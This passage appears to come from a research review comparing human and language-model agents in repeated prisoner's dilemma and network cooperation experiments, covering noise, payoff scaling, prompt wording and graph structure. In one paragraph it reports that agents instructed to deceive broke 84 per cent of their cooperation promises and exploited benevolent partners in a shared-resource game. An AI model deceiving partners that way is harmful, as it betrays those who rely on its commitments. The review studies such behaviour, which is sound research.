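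Payoff information did not increase cooperation. One analysis found that it made participants slightly less cooperative, which makes sense if they copied high earners and most high earners were defectors.

Grujić and Lenaerts also fitted a simple formula for a player's chance of cooperating when payoffs are hidden:

0.215 + 0.352 (if the player just cooperated) + 0.027 × (number of neighbours who just cooperated).

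When payoffs are visible, the chance is 0.038 lower. A player's own last move matters more than the moves of all four neighbours together, which add at most 0.11.

The formula offers a simple reason why the network has so little effect. If a share x of players cooperates, the average player has 4x cooperating neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged. The expected share in the next round is therefore 0.215 + 0.352x + 0.027 × 4x. The share stops changing at x = 0.40, or 0.33 when payoffs are visible, whether neighbours are fixed or shuffled. These levels agree with the experiment, as expected, because the formula comes from the same data. The formula leaves out the moody part of the behaviour, in which the effect of neighbours depends on the player's own last move, so clustering could still have a small effect.

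### When a fixed network did help

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found that having fixed neighbours affected cooperation. Each participant had a place in a ring-shaped network, linked to the same number of people on either side, and saw every neighbour's move and payoff after each round.

In the first experiment, 109 participants at Yale had two neighbours each, and the benefit of helping was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed, but declined when positions were shuffled. The second experiment had 1,163 online participants and lasted 15 rounds. It combined two, four or six neighbours with benefits of two, four or six times the cost. Cooperators formed clusters and cooperation became stable only when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Otherwise, cooperation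 kept declining. As in the first experiment, shuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline.

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments failed because their benefit-to-cost ratios were too low. For payoffs that do not form a donation game, they use (T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S), which equals the benefit-to-cost ratio in a donation game. For the Madrid and Aragón payoffs, this formula gives 17/3, or about 5.7.

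| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Declined as with shuffled neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues (Madrid) | 8 | 5.7 | Settled near 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.7 | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | Fell to about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | Fell to 30–40% |
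| Rand and colleagues, ratio above neighbours | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Became stable |
| Rand and colleagues, other combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Kept declining |

The rule fits the first two rows, but not the Aragón or Grujić and Lenaerts experiments. Rand and his co-authors point out that the Aragón experiment ran each network only once, and suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older participants. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to satisfy the rule, and concluded from their results that the rule may need revision.

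Random switching may explain part of the disagreement. In Rand's successful conditions, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected only 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the others. In theory, cooperation needs a higher ratio when players switch more. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, the minimum with four neighbours is 4.99. Grujić and Lenaerts's ratio of 5 is barely above this, so slightly more switching would have put their groups below the minimum. The Aragón lattice had a wider margin, so it would have taken more switching to put it below. However, people may switch less when cooperation is going well, so the low rate in Rand's successful conditions may be partly a result of stable cooperation.

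These experiments don't support the mechanism behind the noise peak. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators on a ring with two neighbours die out at every noise level K, yet such rings were among the networks on which people kept cooperating. Noise that makes cooperators switch at random also makes cooperation harder to sustain.

People might follow Rand's rule without copying anyone. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, a participant spent 20 points to help both neighbours and received 60 from each neighbour who helped, so one cooperating neighbour was enough to make up for the points spent. Rand and colleagues note that one is enough whenever the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. Participants who cooperate as long as they do not lose points by doing so could therefore produce the same results. An operator could use Rand's rule as a simple design target without needing a noisy evaluator.

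### Direct tests of noise

None of these network experiments added random errors to the payoffs. The closest test, *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006), compared exact and noisy payoffs in games between pairs of people. When people played repeatedly with the same partner, noisy payoffs made them much worse at learning to cooperate, even though they could see their partner's past moves perfectly. When they met a new opponent each time, cooperation declined more slowly with noisy payoffs and so stayed higher.

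This is nearly the reverse of the lattice prediction, in which noise helps only players with fixed neighbours. Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain the result by partial reinforcement, a familiar finding in psychology that people learn more slowly when an action does not always have the same consequence. In their account, noise delays people from learning that cooperation earns more with a regular partner and that defection earns more against a series of strangers.

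The second result resembles what happens in the well-mixed Fermi model, where noise slows the decline of cooperation but cannot stop it. Agents that adjust their behaviour to their own scores might show the same effect, even if they never look at their neighbours' scores.

However, results from pairs may not carry over to networks. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales ran repeated games with groups of two to five people. In pairs, cooperation dipped at first and then rose above 80 per cent, but larger groups behaved quite differently. One likely reason is that a player who must make the same move towards several partners cannot punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators.

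In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested action errors, also in pairs. The computer sometimes carried out a different move from the one a player had chosen. People still cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that continued cooperation could be in both players' interest. In those games, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies did not retaliate after a single defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. FORRT's database of replication attempts lists a successful 2016 replication by Camerer and others.

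In this case people coped with noise by forgiving it, much as the forgiving versions of tit-for-tat do in models. Forgiveness makes errors less damaging, but it doesn't make them useful.

Noise helped people in a network experiment that Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published in 2017, but the task was a colouring game, not a prisoner's dilemma. About 4,000 people took part, in networks of 20, and a group succeeded when no two neighbours had chosen the same colour. The researchers added three bots to some networks and had them choose colours at random 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent level worked best. Bots with a small amount of randomness, placed in central positions, cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent.

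This is a coordination problem, because everyone wants the same outcome and nobody gains by letting the others down. A group can still get stuck with some conflicts unresolved, even when each player has made the best choice given their neighbours' colours. An occasional random choice disturbs the arrangement and gives the group another chance to find a solution. There are no defectors in this game, so noise can help without weakening a defector's payoff lead. Agents that divide up tasks or choose compatible file formats might benefit from a little randomness in the same way, even if they never copy better-scoring neighbours.

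## Language-model agents under noise in two-player games

People playing in pairs coped with mistaken moves by forgiving them. Language models have also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and in a few studies random errors changed some of their moves. These games show whether errors help or hurt cooperation without a network, and whether the agents respond to payoffs as the choice noise K assumes. They cannot reproduce the lattice noise peak, because the two players have nobody else to copy.

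### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompts. The direct prompt described the game, the rewriting prompt also told the model to criticise and revise its strategy, and the disguised prompt presented the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. ChatGPT-4o then turned every strategy into code.

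Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to the opposite move. The table gives the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies met.

| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, direct | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, rewriting | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, disguised | 2.82 | 2.74 |
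| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewriting | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disguised | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 at this error rate, only 0.11 less than without errors. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25, the same as two players tossing coins. Claude's strategies from the first two prompts averaged even less, so most of their loss came from how they reacted to mistakes. With the disguised prompt, Claude's strategies lost little. Willis and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising an accidental defection when the setting is realistic.

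To find out which attitude would spread, they formed populations of 12 players in which everyone played everyone. A computer program repeatedly copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaced a random player with the copy. A run ended when all 12 had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude that began with a third of the players would take over in a third of the runs.

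Starting from equal numbers, aggressive strategies won 4 to 19 per cent of runs without errors and 15 to 37 per cent of runs with errors, depending on the model and prompt. Willis and colleagues propose that noise can "mask aggression", because a player cannot tell whether a defection was deliberate and so has less reason to retaliate.

Their payoffs only partly support this. With errors, aggressive strategies earned more against cooperative ones in some pairings and less in others, whereas cooperative strategies earned less from each other with every prompt. Aggressive wins rose most for Claude's rewritten strategies, from 16 to 37 per cent. With the payoffs for those strategies, an aggressive player in an evenly mixed population would earn about 2.04 per round without errors and 2.03 with them, while a cooperative player would drop from 2.51 to 2.06. Cooperators would lose most of what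 they had gained from meeting each other.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Aggressive strategies won more often with errors than without them in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The next table shows averages across the twelve combinations.

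| Starting population | Expected from chance alone | Aggressive wins, no errors | Aggressive wins, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 42% | 65% |

The results with errors are close to what chance would produce, so for most of these models the errors seem to have weakened selection without giving aggression an advantage. Zúñiga Bolívar instead describes the change as a shift towards aggression. The clearest exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt, where aggressive strategies won 40 per cent of the runs that started with equal numbers and 77 per cent of those that started with an aggressive majority, more than chance would explain.

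Weaker selection slows the spread of defectors in the well-mixed Fermi model, but here it hurts cooperation because these strategies can retaliate. Selection therefore already favoured the cooperative strategies, and the errors removed part of that advantage.

The effect of errors varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4 Mini's rewritten cooperative strategies won 70 per cent of runs without errors and 42 per cent with them, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 40 per cent either way. Averaged over prompts, errors reduced the share of runs won by cooperative strategies by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that sampling error could explain the difference between these two models. Each company's model also coded its own strategies, so differences between companies may partly reflect the coding.

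Neither study could have found a peak in cooperation, because each compared only two error rates. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) varied the rate more finely, though with agents that are not language models, and reports near-perfect cooperation without errors. At an error rate of 5 per cent, agents that allowed for accidental defections cooperated more than agents that took every move at face value. Between error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the forgiving agents' cooperation collapsed to about 25 per cent. If language models have a similar threshold, a test at 10 per cent alone could mislead about cooperation at both lower and higher error rates.

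### Mistaken moves in live play

An agent playing a strategy written as code cannot reconsider or explain its moves during a match. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, instead had the model choose every move. They used one fairly small open model, Gemma-3-12B, in 30-round games with the same payoffs and 10 per cent error rate. They warned the model in the prompt that either player might occasionally take an unintended action.

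Without messages, agents told only to maximise their own payoff retaliated more harshly than tit-for-tat. After both players had defected, these agents had only a 0.09 probability per round of returning to cooperation, so they took about 11 rounds on average to do so. If that figure counts intended moves, more than half of their cooperative moves after mutual defection were accidental.

In another condition, each agent could send its opponent one sentence per round. The probability of returning to cooperation rose to 0.22, cutting the average wait to between four and five rounds. In one game, both agents defected for two rounds, and one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round and in most of the remaining rounds.

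The messages helped because these agents were nearly always honest. Agents told to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. The benevolent agents could not withhold the resource from the deceiver without also withholding it from each other. Messages therefore repair the damage from errors most reliably when each agent can respond to each partner separately. An agent that makes a single move towards all its neighbours cannot do this.

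Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not report games without errors, so their results do not show how much of the mutual defection came from mistakes. In the silent game they describe most closely, cooperation began to break down when one agent deliberately defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 both had settled into defection.

Some models are less harsh than Gemma. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave occasional defections, whereas GPT-4 defected permanently after a single one. A failed tool call mistaken for a defection could therefore permanently end cooperation with a player like GPT-4.

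### Multiplying every payoff

Experimenters can also study noise by scaling the payoffs, because the Fermi rule depends only on the payoff difference divided by K. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing K by ten. If K is a fixed property of the agents, an experimenter can therefore vary the effective noise over a wide range without changing the agents.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five models played against itself, in five languages and with a persona line telling each agent that it was cooperative or selfish. Each of the 10,000 games lasted ten rounds, and the agents knew the number of rounds. The payoffs were penalties to minimise. At a factor of 1, each player got a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for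 mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and its partner got 10.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | As payoffs grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dipped, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose steeply |

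For comparison, Han and colleagues modeled a population of 100 players that copy each other by the Fermi rule, with no network. The players could always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or repeat moves that had worked and change those that had not. As payoffs grew, permanent defection became more common and eventually took over almost completely. It increased with payoffs for all 80 sets of parameters they tried. In contrast, when results from the five language models were pooled, fewer games resembled permanent defection as payoffs grew. GPT and Grok account for most of this decline.

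Han and colleagues point out that K in their calculation governs which strategies spread by copying, whereas the language models were fixed agents in pairs with nobody to copy. The mismatch between the calculation and the language-model results therefore does not show that language models would fail to copy neighbours by the Fermi rule.

It is stronger evidence against using K to describe how a model chooses its own moves. Suppose an agent used a Fermi rule to choose between cooperating and defecting, based on the penalties it expected from each. At small enough payoffs, it would choose each about half the time, even if it took later rounds into account. As payoffs grew, it would choose one option more and more consistently.

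Several models played less regularly at the largest payoffs than at the smallest. Han and colleagues identified which of four strategies best fitted each agent's ten moves, then counted the moves that departed from it. An agent choosing by coin toss would average about three departures. Qwen and Gemini played very regularly at the smallest payoffs, averaging 0.27 and 0.48 departures, but averaged 1.14 and 1.36 at the largest. Only Grok became clearly more regular.

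Cooperation changed significantly with payoff size in all five models, mostly where the payoffs were multiplied by 1 or less. A very small K would explain regular play at the smallest payoffs, but larger payoffs should then have changed almost nothing. They should also have changed almost nothing if a model responds only to the relative sizes of the payoffs, because its K would then grow in proportion to them.

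Averages can also make regular behaviour look like noise. Qwen cooperated in roughly half of its moves at small payoffs, as a coin-tossing agent would. But where no penalty exceeded 1, it cooperated 91 percentage points more often when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative. Gemini and Claude also cooperated more under the selfish persona at those payoffs, but at larger payoffs they cooperated more under the cooperative persona.

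Han and colleagues consider several possible causes, including the rarity of small decimals in training text and the prompt's story and persona, which stay the same as the payoffs grow. The Chinese and Arabic prompts were also inconsistent, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. This wording was the same at every payoff scale, so it cannot by itself explain why behaviour changed with scale within a language.

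An earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), used only three factors and older models. It also reported that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs.

Evidence on whether the models respond to incentives is mixed. *FAIRGAME* (2025) changed the structure of the payoffs instead of their scale, and all its models became more selfish when the dilemma was harsher and more cooperative when it was milder. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes other work in which models' cooperation hardly responded to the reward for cooperating or to the chance that the game would continue.

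A K that an operator measures on one scoring scale may therefore not apply to another. If agents follow the Fermi rule with a fixed K, changing the evaluator's scale from 0–1 to 0–100 makes copying a hundred times more sensitive to the same relative lead. If they behave like the models in these games, the change could raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model.

### How much wording matters

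Changing the prompt without changing the game can affect cooperation more than errors do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds and varied how the prompt presented the same information. When they replaced a plain statement of GPT-5.2's persona with a descriptive one, cooperation fell from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent.

Ye and colleagues used the same payoffs for mutual cooperation and lone defection as Willis and colleagues, so average payoffs allow a rough comparison.

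| Change | Difference in average payoff per round, across models |
|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 0.14 to 1.49 |
| Framing of the game (neutral, moral or in terms of risk) | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Format of the agent's memory | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| 10% action errors, cooperative strategies (Willis and colleagues) | 0.08 to 0.92 |

The first three rows give the largest difference among several versions of the prompt, which makes those effects look somewhat bigger, and the studies used different models. Even so, for some models the format of a persona affects cooperation more than one mistaken move in ten does. The format of the memory mostly has a smaller effect, and it changed cooperation significantly only for GPT-5.2, by 6 percentage points.

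Part of the persona effect comes from the interaction between the two agents. The new format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two copies of the model played each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed more when they played copies of themselves, but DeepSeek changed less.

Such large effects are not typical. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in five kinds of game. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing what the agents were told or how the game was set up changed it in 56 of 111. But in one of the eight, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions cut a model's cooperation by 58 points.

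The amount of history an agent sees can also affect how often it cooperates. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it saw no past rounds, but only about 70 per cent of the time when it saw 80 of them.

An agent usually reads the same persona in every round, so the wording pushes it in the same direction each time. These influences therefore act much like a biased evaluator, not like the noise in the lattice models. If agents with different prompts share a network, some may defect persistently for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' scores. If adding noise requires a new sentence in the prompt, that sentence could change cooperation more than the noise does.

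### Errors in the payoffs themselves

No published experiment seems to have added random errors to the payoffs shown to pairs of language models. The studies above test action errors, exact payoffs on different scales, and wording. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes closer to testing observation errors, because some agents' moves reach the group in corrupted form. But its game is a stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating as long as enough others do, so players have no temptation to exploit cooperators.

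Modest payoff errors would probably have little effect in a two-player game, even if an agent saw only its own score and had to infer its partner's move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperated gets either 3 or 0, and one that defected gets either 5 or 1. The best noise level for cooperation in Perc's lattice model is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.4 on this scale, where mutual cooperation scores 2 more than mutual defection. At that level, an agent that remembered its own move and picked the nearer possible payoff would misread a partner's defection less than once in 5,000 rounds. A cooperating agent would misread its partner 5 per cent of the time only if the standard deviation rose to about 0.9.

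That calculation assumes that the agent responds sensibly to the numbers, and the payoff-scaling results give reason to doubt this. Random errors can turn a payoff of 3 into 2.87, so the agents see unfamiliar decimals as well as inaccurate scores. A fair test would need a control group that sees exact payoffs in the same format, such as 3.00, and should repeat the comparison on more than one payoff scale.

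## Language-model agents on fixed networks

Several teams have put a language model at every node of a graph and let each model choose its own move every round. None of the teams seems to have added random errors to the payoffs, but their experiments do bear on two assumptions behind the lattice prediction: that fixed neighbours help cooperators, and that agents respond to what their neighbours earn.

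### Rings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In an early experiment, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring study by Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. (A different team scaled the payoffs in two-player games.) *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* reports the results for rings of 8 and 25 agents. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory and to aim for as many points as possible. After every round, each agent read what its neighbours had chosen and earned.

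In the smaller experiment, each agent had two neighbours and helping gave a benefit six times its cost. People had kept cooperating under these conditions when their neighbours were fixed. GPT-4 instead cooperated more when its partners changed at random than on the fixed ring. GPT-3.5 never settled into cooperation on the ring and tended to alternate between high and low cooperation from round to round.

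The larger experiment lasted about 15 rounds and tested combinations of two, four or six neighbours with benefits of two, four or six times the cost. Han and colleagues ran each combination five times. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every combination. GPT-4 cooperated most when it had few neighbours and the benefit was large.

Han and colleagues conclude that neither model recognises the network it is in. They also write that GPT-4 tends to cooperate whenever the benefit-to-cost ratio is at least as large as the number of neighbours, which is close to Rand's rule for people. The two statements are compatible because the prompt gives the cost, the benefit and every neighbour's result, so GPT-4 could respond to those numbers without inferring anything about the rest of the network.

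On these rings, defectors earned more than cooperators under all settings, yet cooperators remained a large part of both populations. If agents had reliably copied better earners, cooperation would have fallen. Fifteen rounds may be too few for noisy copying to have that effect, but there is no sign that the agents based their choices on payoffs.

GPT-4 did respond to its neighbours' moves. In a separate test, an agent began with four cooperating neighbours, and the experimenters replaced them with defectors in stages over 25 rounds. GPT-4 cooperated often at first and almost never once three of the four neighbours defected. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50 per cent of the time at first and somewhat less by the end. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of how Claude behaved. GPT-4 therefore looks more like a conditional cooperator than an agent that copies high earners.

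### The Aragón networks with Llama 4

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2026 on the lattice (625 agents) and the heterogeneous network (604 agents) that the Aragón students had played on. In the control runs, each agent's neighbours changed every round in the same sequence as in the student experiment.

The agents also received the same payoffs per neighbour as the students: 7 units for mutual cooperation, 10 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 otherwise. The moves were labelled with colours to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. From the second round on, the prompt listed each neighbour's last choice and exact payoff, along with the agent's own. The agent replied with a colour and a reason.

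Two features of the prompt limit how far the results apply to teams of AI agents. The prompt described each agent's neighbours as human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected behaviour. The published text for later rounds also does not repeat the payoff table. Unless the software passed on the earlier instructions, agents had to work out the game from the choices and payoffs they saw, which ought to encourage copying.

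The team first compared nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and Llama 4's cooperation was closest to the students'. Some of the variation may come from the software, which made an agent cooperate by default if it could not read the agent's reply after ten attempts. This did not happen with Llama 4, which the team used for the remaining experiments.

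The table shows average cooperation. The spread is the standard deviation across individuals, in percentage points.

| Network and neighbours | Llama 4 | Students | Spread, Llama 4 | Spread, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 29.1% | 36.8% | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| Lattice, shuffled | 23.8% | 29.2% | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 31.4% | 40.5% | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Heterogeneous, shuffled | 36.1% | 32.2% | 8.9 | 20.9 |

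The averages are fairly similar, but the team had picked Llama 4 because its average on the lattice was close to the students'. Individual behaviour is a better test, and it shows only a weak resemblance. If every individual cooperated with the same probability each round, the spread between individuals would be 5.5 to 7 points. The spread among the Llama 4 agents on the lattice was close to that, so they behaved almost like 625 copies of one player, while the students differed from each other far more.

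Fixed neighbours raised Llama 4's cooperation by 5 points on the lattice and lowered it by 5 points on the heterogeneous network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the fixed-neighbour runs 20 times but ran most other conditions only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Network reciprocity would require fixed neighbours to raise cooperation consistently, and they did not.

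Copying is not needed to explain an effect that changes sign. Llama 4's response to cooperating neighbours was not consistently linear, unlike the response in Grujić and Lenaerts's formula for people. When the response is curved, an agent with four cooperating neighbours and one with none can cooperate more or less, on average, than two agents with two each, so clustering can raise or lower cooperation.

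### What the agents react to

The published figures also show how much an agent's next move depended on its last. Llama 4 agents on the fixed lattice repeated their last move 57.9 per cent of the time and switched the other 42.1 per cent. When the cooperation rate is roughly steady, about half of all switches must be from defection to cooperation, which is 21 per cent of all moves. Since 71 per cent of moves were defections, an agent that had just defected cooperated next with a probability of about 0.30. The same calculation gives the other figures.

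| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, chance of cooperating next | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Students, chance of cooperating next | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Students who had cooperated tended to keep cooperating, whereas Llama 4 agents were about equally likely to cooperate whatever they had just done. Groups of cooperators can hardly last on a lattice if nearly three quarters of their members defect in the next round.

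Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that Llama 4's cooperation varied with the number of neighbours that had just cooperated, often more steeply than the students' did. On the lattice, however, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The Madrid students had shown a slight tendency to do the same, but the Aragón students had not.

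This pattern could come from payoff-based copying, which predicts less cooperation as a defector's number of cooperating neighbours rises from one to four. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 40, while each of those neighbours earns at most 21 because the defector gives them nothing. A defector that copies better earners would then keep defecting. With one cooperating neighbour, the defector earns only 10 and may well see that neighbour earning more.

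If defectors switch by copying their neighbours, those with no cooperating neighbours should never switch, because they have nobody to copy. But an agent that looks only at its own score would be most likely to switch in that position, because it has just earned nothing. If the downward slope in switching extends to defectors with no cooperating neighbours, copying cannot be the main cause. A cleaner test would hide the neighbours' payoffs, as Grujić and Lenaerts did with people, but no experiment on this network has done so.

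### Random players and random temperatures

Two further sets of runs added randomness, and a reader could easily mistake either for a test of the noise peak.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the Llama 4 agents on the lattice with players that tossed a fair coin every round. With 20 per cent random players, the rise and fall of cooperation followed the students' more closely. The correlation between the two curves rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and that between their round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. The spread of individual behaviour was closest to the students' when half the players were random. An intermediate level of randomness therefore maximised the agents' resemblance to people, not their cooperation.

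Random players differ from payoff noise in two ways. Payoff noise helps cooperators on a lattice because it obscures small payoff differences more than large ones, but random players choose by coin toss and don't compare payoffs. The same 20 per cent of agents also play randomly in every round, while the rest still see exact payoffs.

Players with a very high K still copy their neighbours regardless of payoffs, so cooperation can die out among them by chance. Coin-tossers differ even from these players because they cooperate half the time whatever happens around them. If coin-tossers make up 20 per cent of the population, they alone add 10 percentage points to average cooperation, and cooperation can never disappear.

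The random players may also have made the Llama 4 agents less cooperative. Random players choose by coin toss and so repeat their last move half the time, which lets us work out from the population averages how often the Llama 4 agents repeated theirs. That rate rises from 58 per cent with no random players to 67 per cent when a fifth of the players are random and 75 per cent when two fifths are. The Llama 4 agents mostly defected to begin with, so the most likely explanation is that they defected more consistently when more of the players were random.

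In the second set of runs, the team drew Llama 4's sampling temperatures at random between 0 and 2. The results on the lattice were similar to those from the main runs. This shows that the findings do not depend on one temperature setting, but it provides little evidence about the effect of noisy payoff evaluation as defined in the lattice models.

Llama 4 mostly defects. If its choices do not depend on how much more its neighbours earned, a higher temperature only makes it cooperate more often by chance, which produces no peak in cooperation. The prompts also contained exact payoffs at every temperature, so no agent misjudged what a neighbour had earned.

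Mixing temperatures would hide a peak in cooperation in any case. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.29 at temperature 1 would never cooperate at temperature 0 and would cooperate with probability 0.39 at temperature 2. Its average cooperation rate over temperatures from 0 to 2 is 0.24, close to 0.29, even though temperature strongly affects each choice. To find a peak, an experimenter would have to run the whole population at one temperature at a time and compare the cooperation rates.

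### Personality and graph type

Other experiments kept randomness constant and changed the graph. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) placed 50 agents on four kinds of graph, with an average of about four neighbours per agent. Most runs used the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and chose a separate move for each neighbour. Before choosing, it saw their shared history, that neighbour's personality type and the share of its neighbours that had just cooperated, but not its neighbours' total payoffs.

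Qiu's cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperate, so it is lower than the share of cooperative moves. On the regular graph, a rate of 47.8 per cent and the reported payoffs imply that about two thirds of all moves were cooperative. The table gives the rate for three random seeds, which determine the graph's links and which agent gets which personality. It also gives the clustering for the first seed, which is the share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are linked to each other.

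| Graph | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, few links rewired | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, many links rewired | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% | 0.14 |
| Scale-free (a few highly connected agents) | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.26 |

Qiu concludes that long-range shortcuts destabilise cooperation, because tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators. The clustering figures contradict this explanation, since the graph with the most cooperation has the least clustering. Its clustering value of 0.09 is what one would expect if its links were random, so it seems to consist mostly of shortcuts.

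In a simpler pattern, cooperation falls as the number of neighbours varies more between agents. Every agent on the regular graph has four neighbours, rewiring makes the number vary, and it varies most on the scale-free graph. For two of the three seeds, and in single runs with 100 and 300 agents, cooperation was highest on the regular graph, lower after rewiring and lowest on the scale-free graph. It is unclear why this variation would matter, and changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the graph.

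The graph seems to affect these agents only through the text that summarises what their neighbours did. When Qiu removed that text, cooperation fell to between 23 and 25 per cent on all four graphs, and the differences between the graphs disappeared. Responding to neighbours' behaviour is again closer to conditional cooperation than to copying successful neighbours.

The agents' personalities affected cooperation more than the graph did. In two-player games, agents with "feeling" types cooperated in 76 per cent of their moves and those with "thinking" types in 22 per cent. On the scale-free graph, giving the best-connected tenth of agents a sociable, caring type instead of a commanding one raised cooperation from 28.0 to 67.5 per cent. These hubs take part in a large share of all the games, so changing their personalities changes many results directly, even if no behaviour spreads. The increase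 is therefore not enough to show that hubs determine the outcome for everyone, though Qiu treats it as evidence of this.

Two other models gave much smaller differences between graphs. Gemma 3 stayed between 13 and 18 per cent, with the scale-free graph highest, and a small version of Qwen 2.5 stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

### Fewer neighbours, more cooperation

The number of neighbours has a more consistent effect than the shape of the graph. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played 16 rounds of a game in which helping cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Agents could add and drop links after every round, so the experimenters controlled only the starting graph.

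Llama 3 and Mistral cooperated in at least 86 per cent of moves from every starting graph. Gemma 3 cooperated in 19 per cent of moves from a small-world starting graph, 47 per cent from a scale-free one and 76 per cent from a random one. Fardnia and colleagues attribute the 76 per cent to the random structure, but their starting graphs also differed in density. In the runs that mixed different models, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven on the small-world graph, 3.5 on the scale-free graph and 2.5 on the random one. Gemma 3 may have cooperated more on the random graph because cooperating with fewer neighbours reduced its own payoff less.

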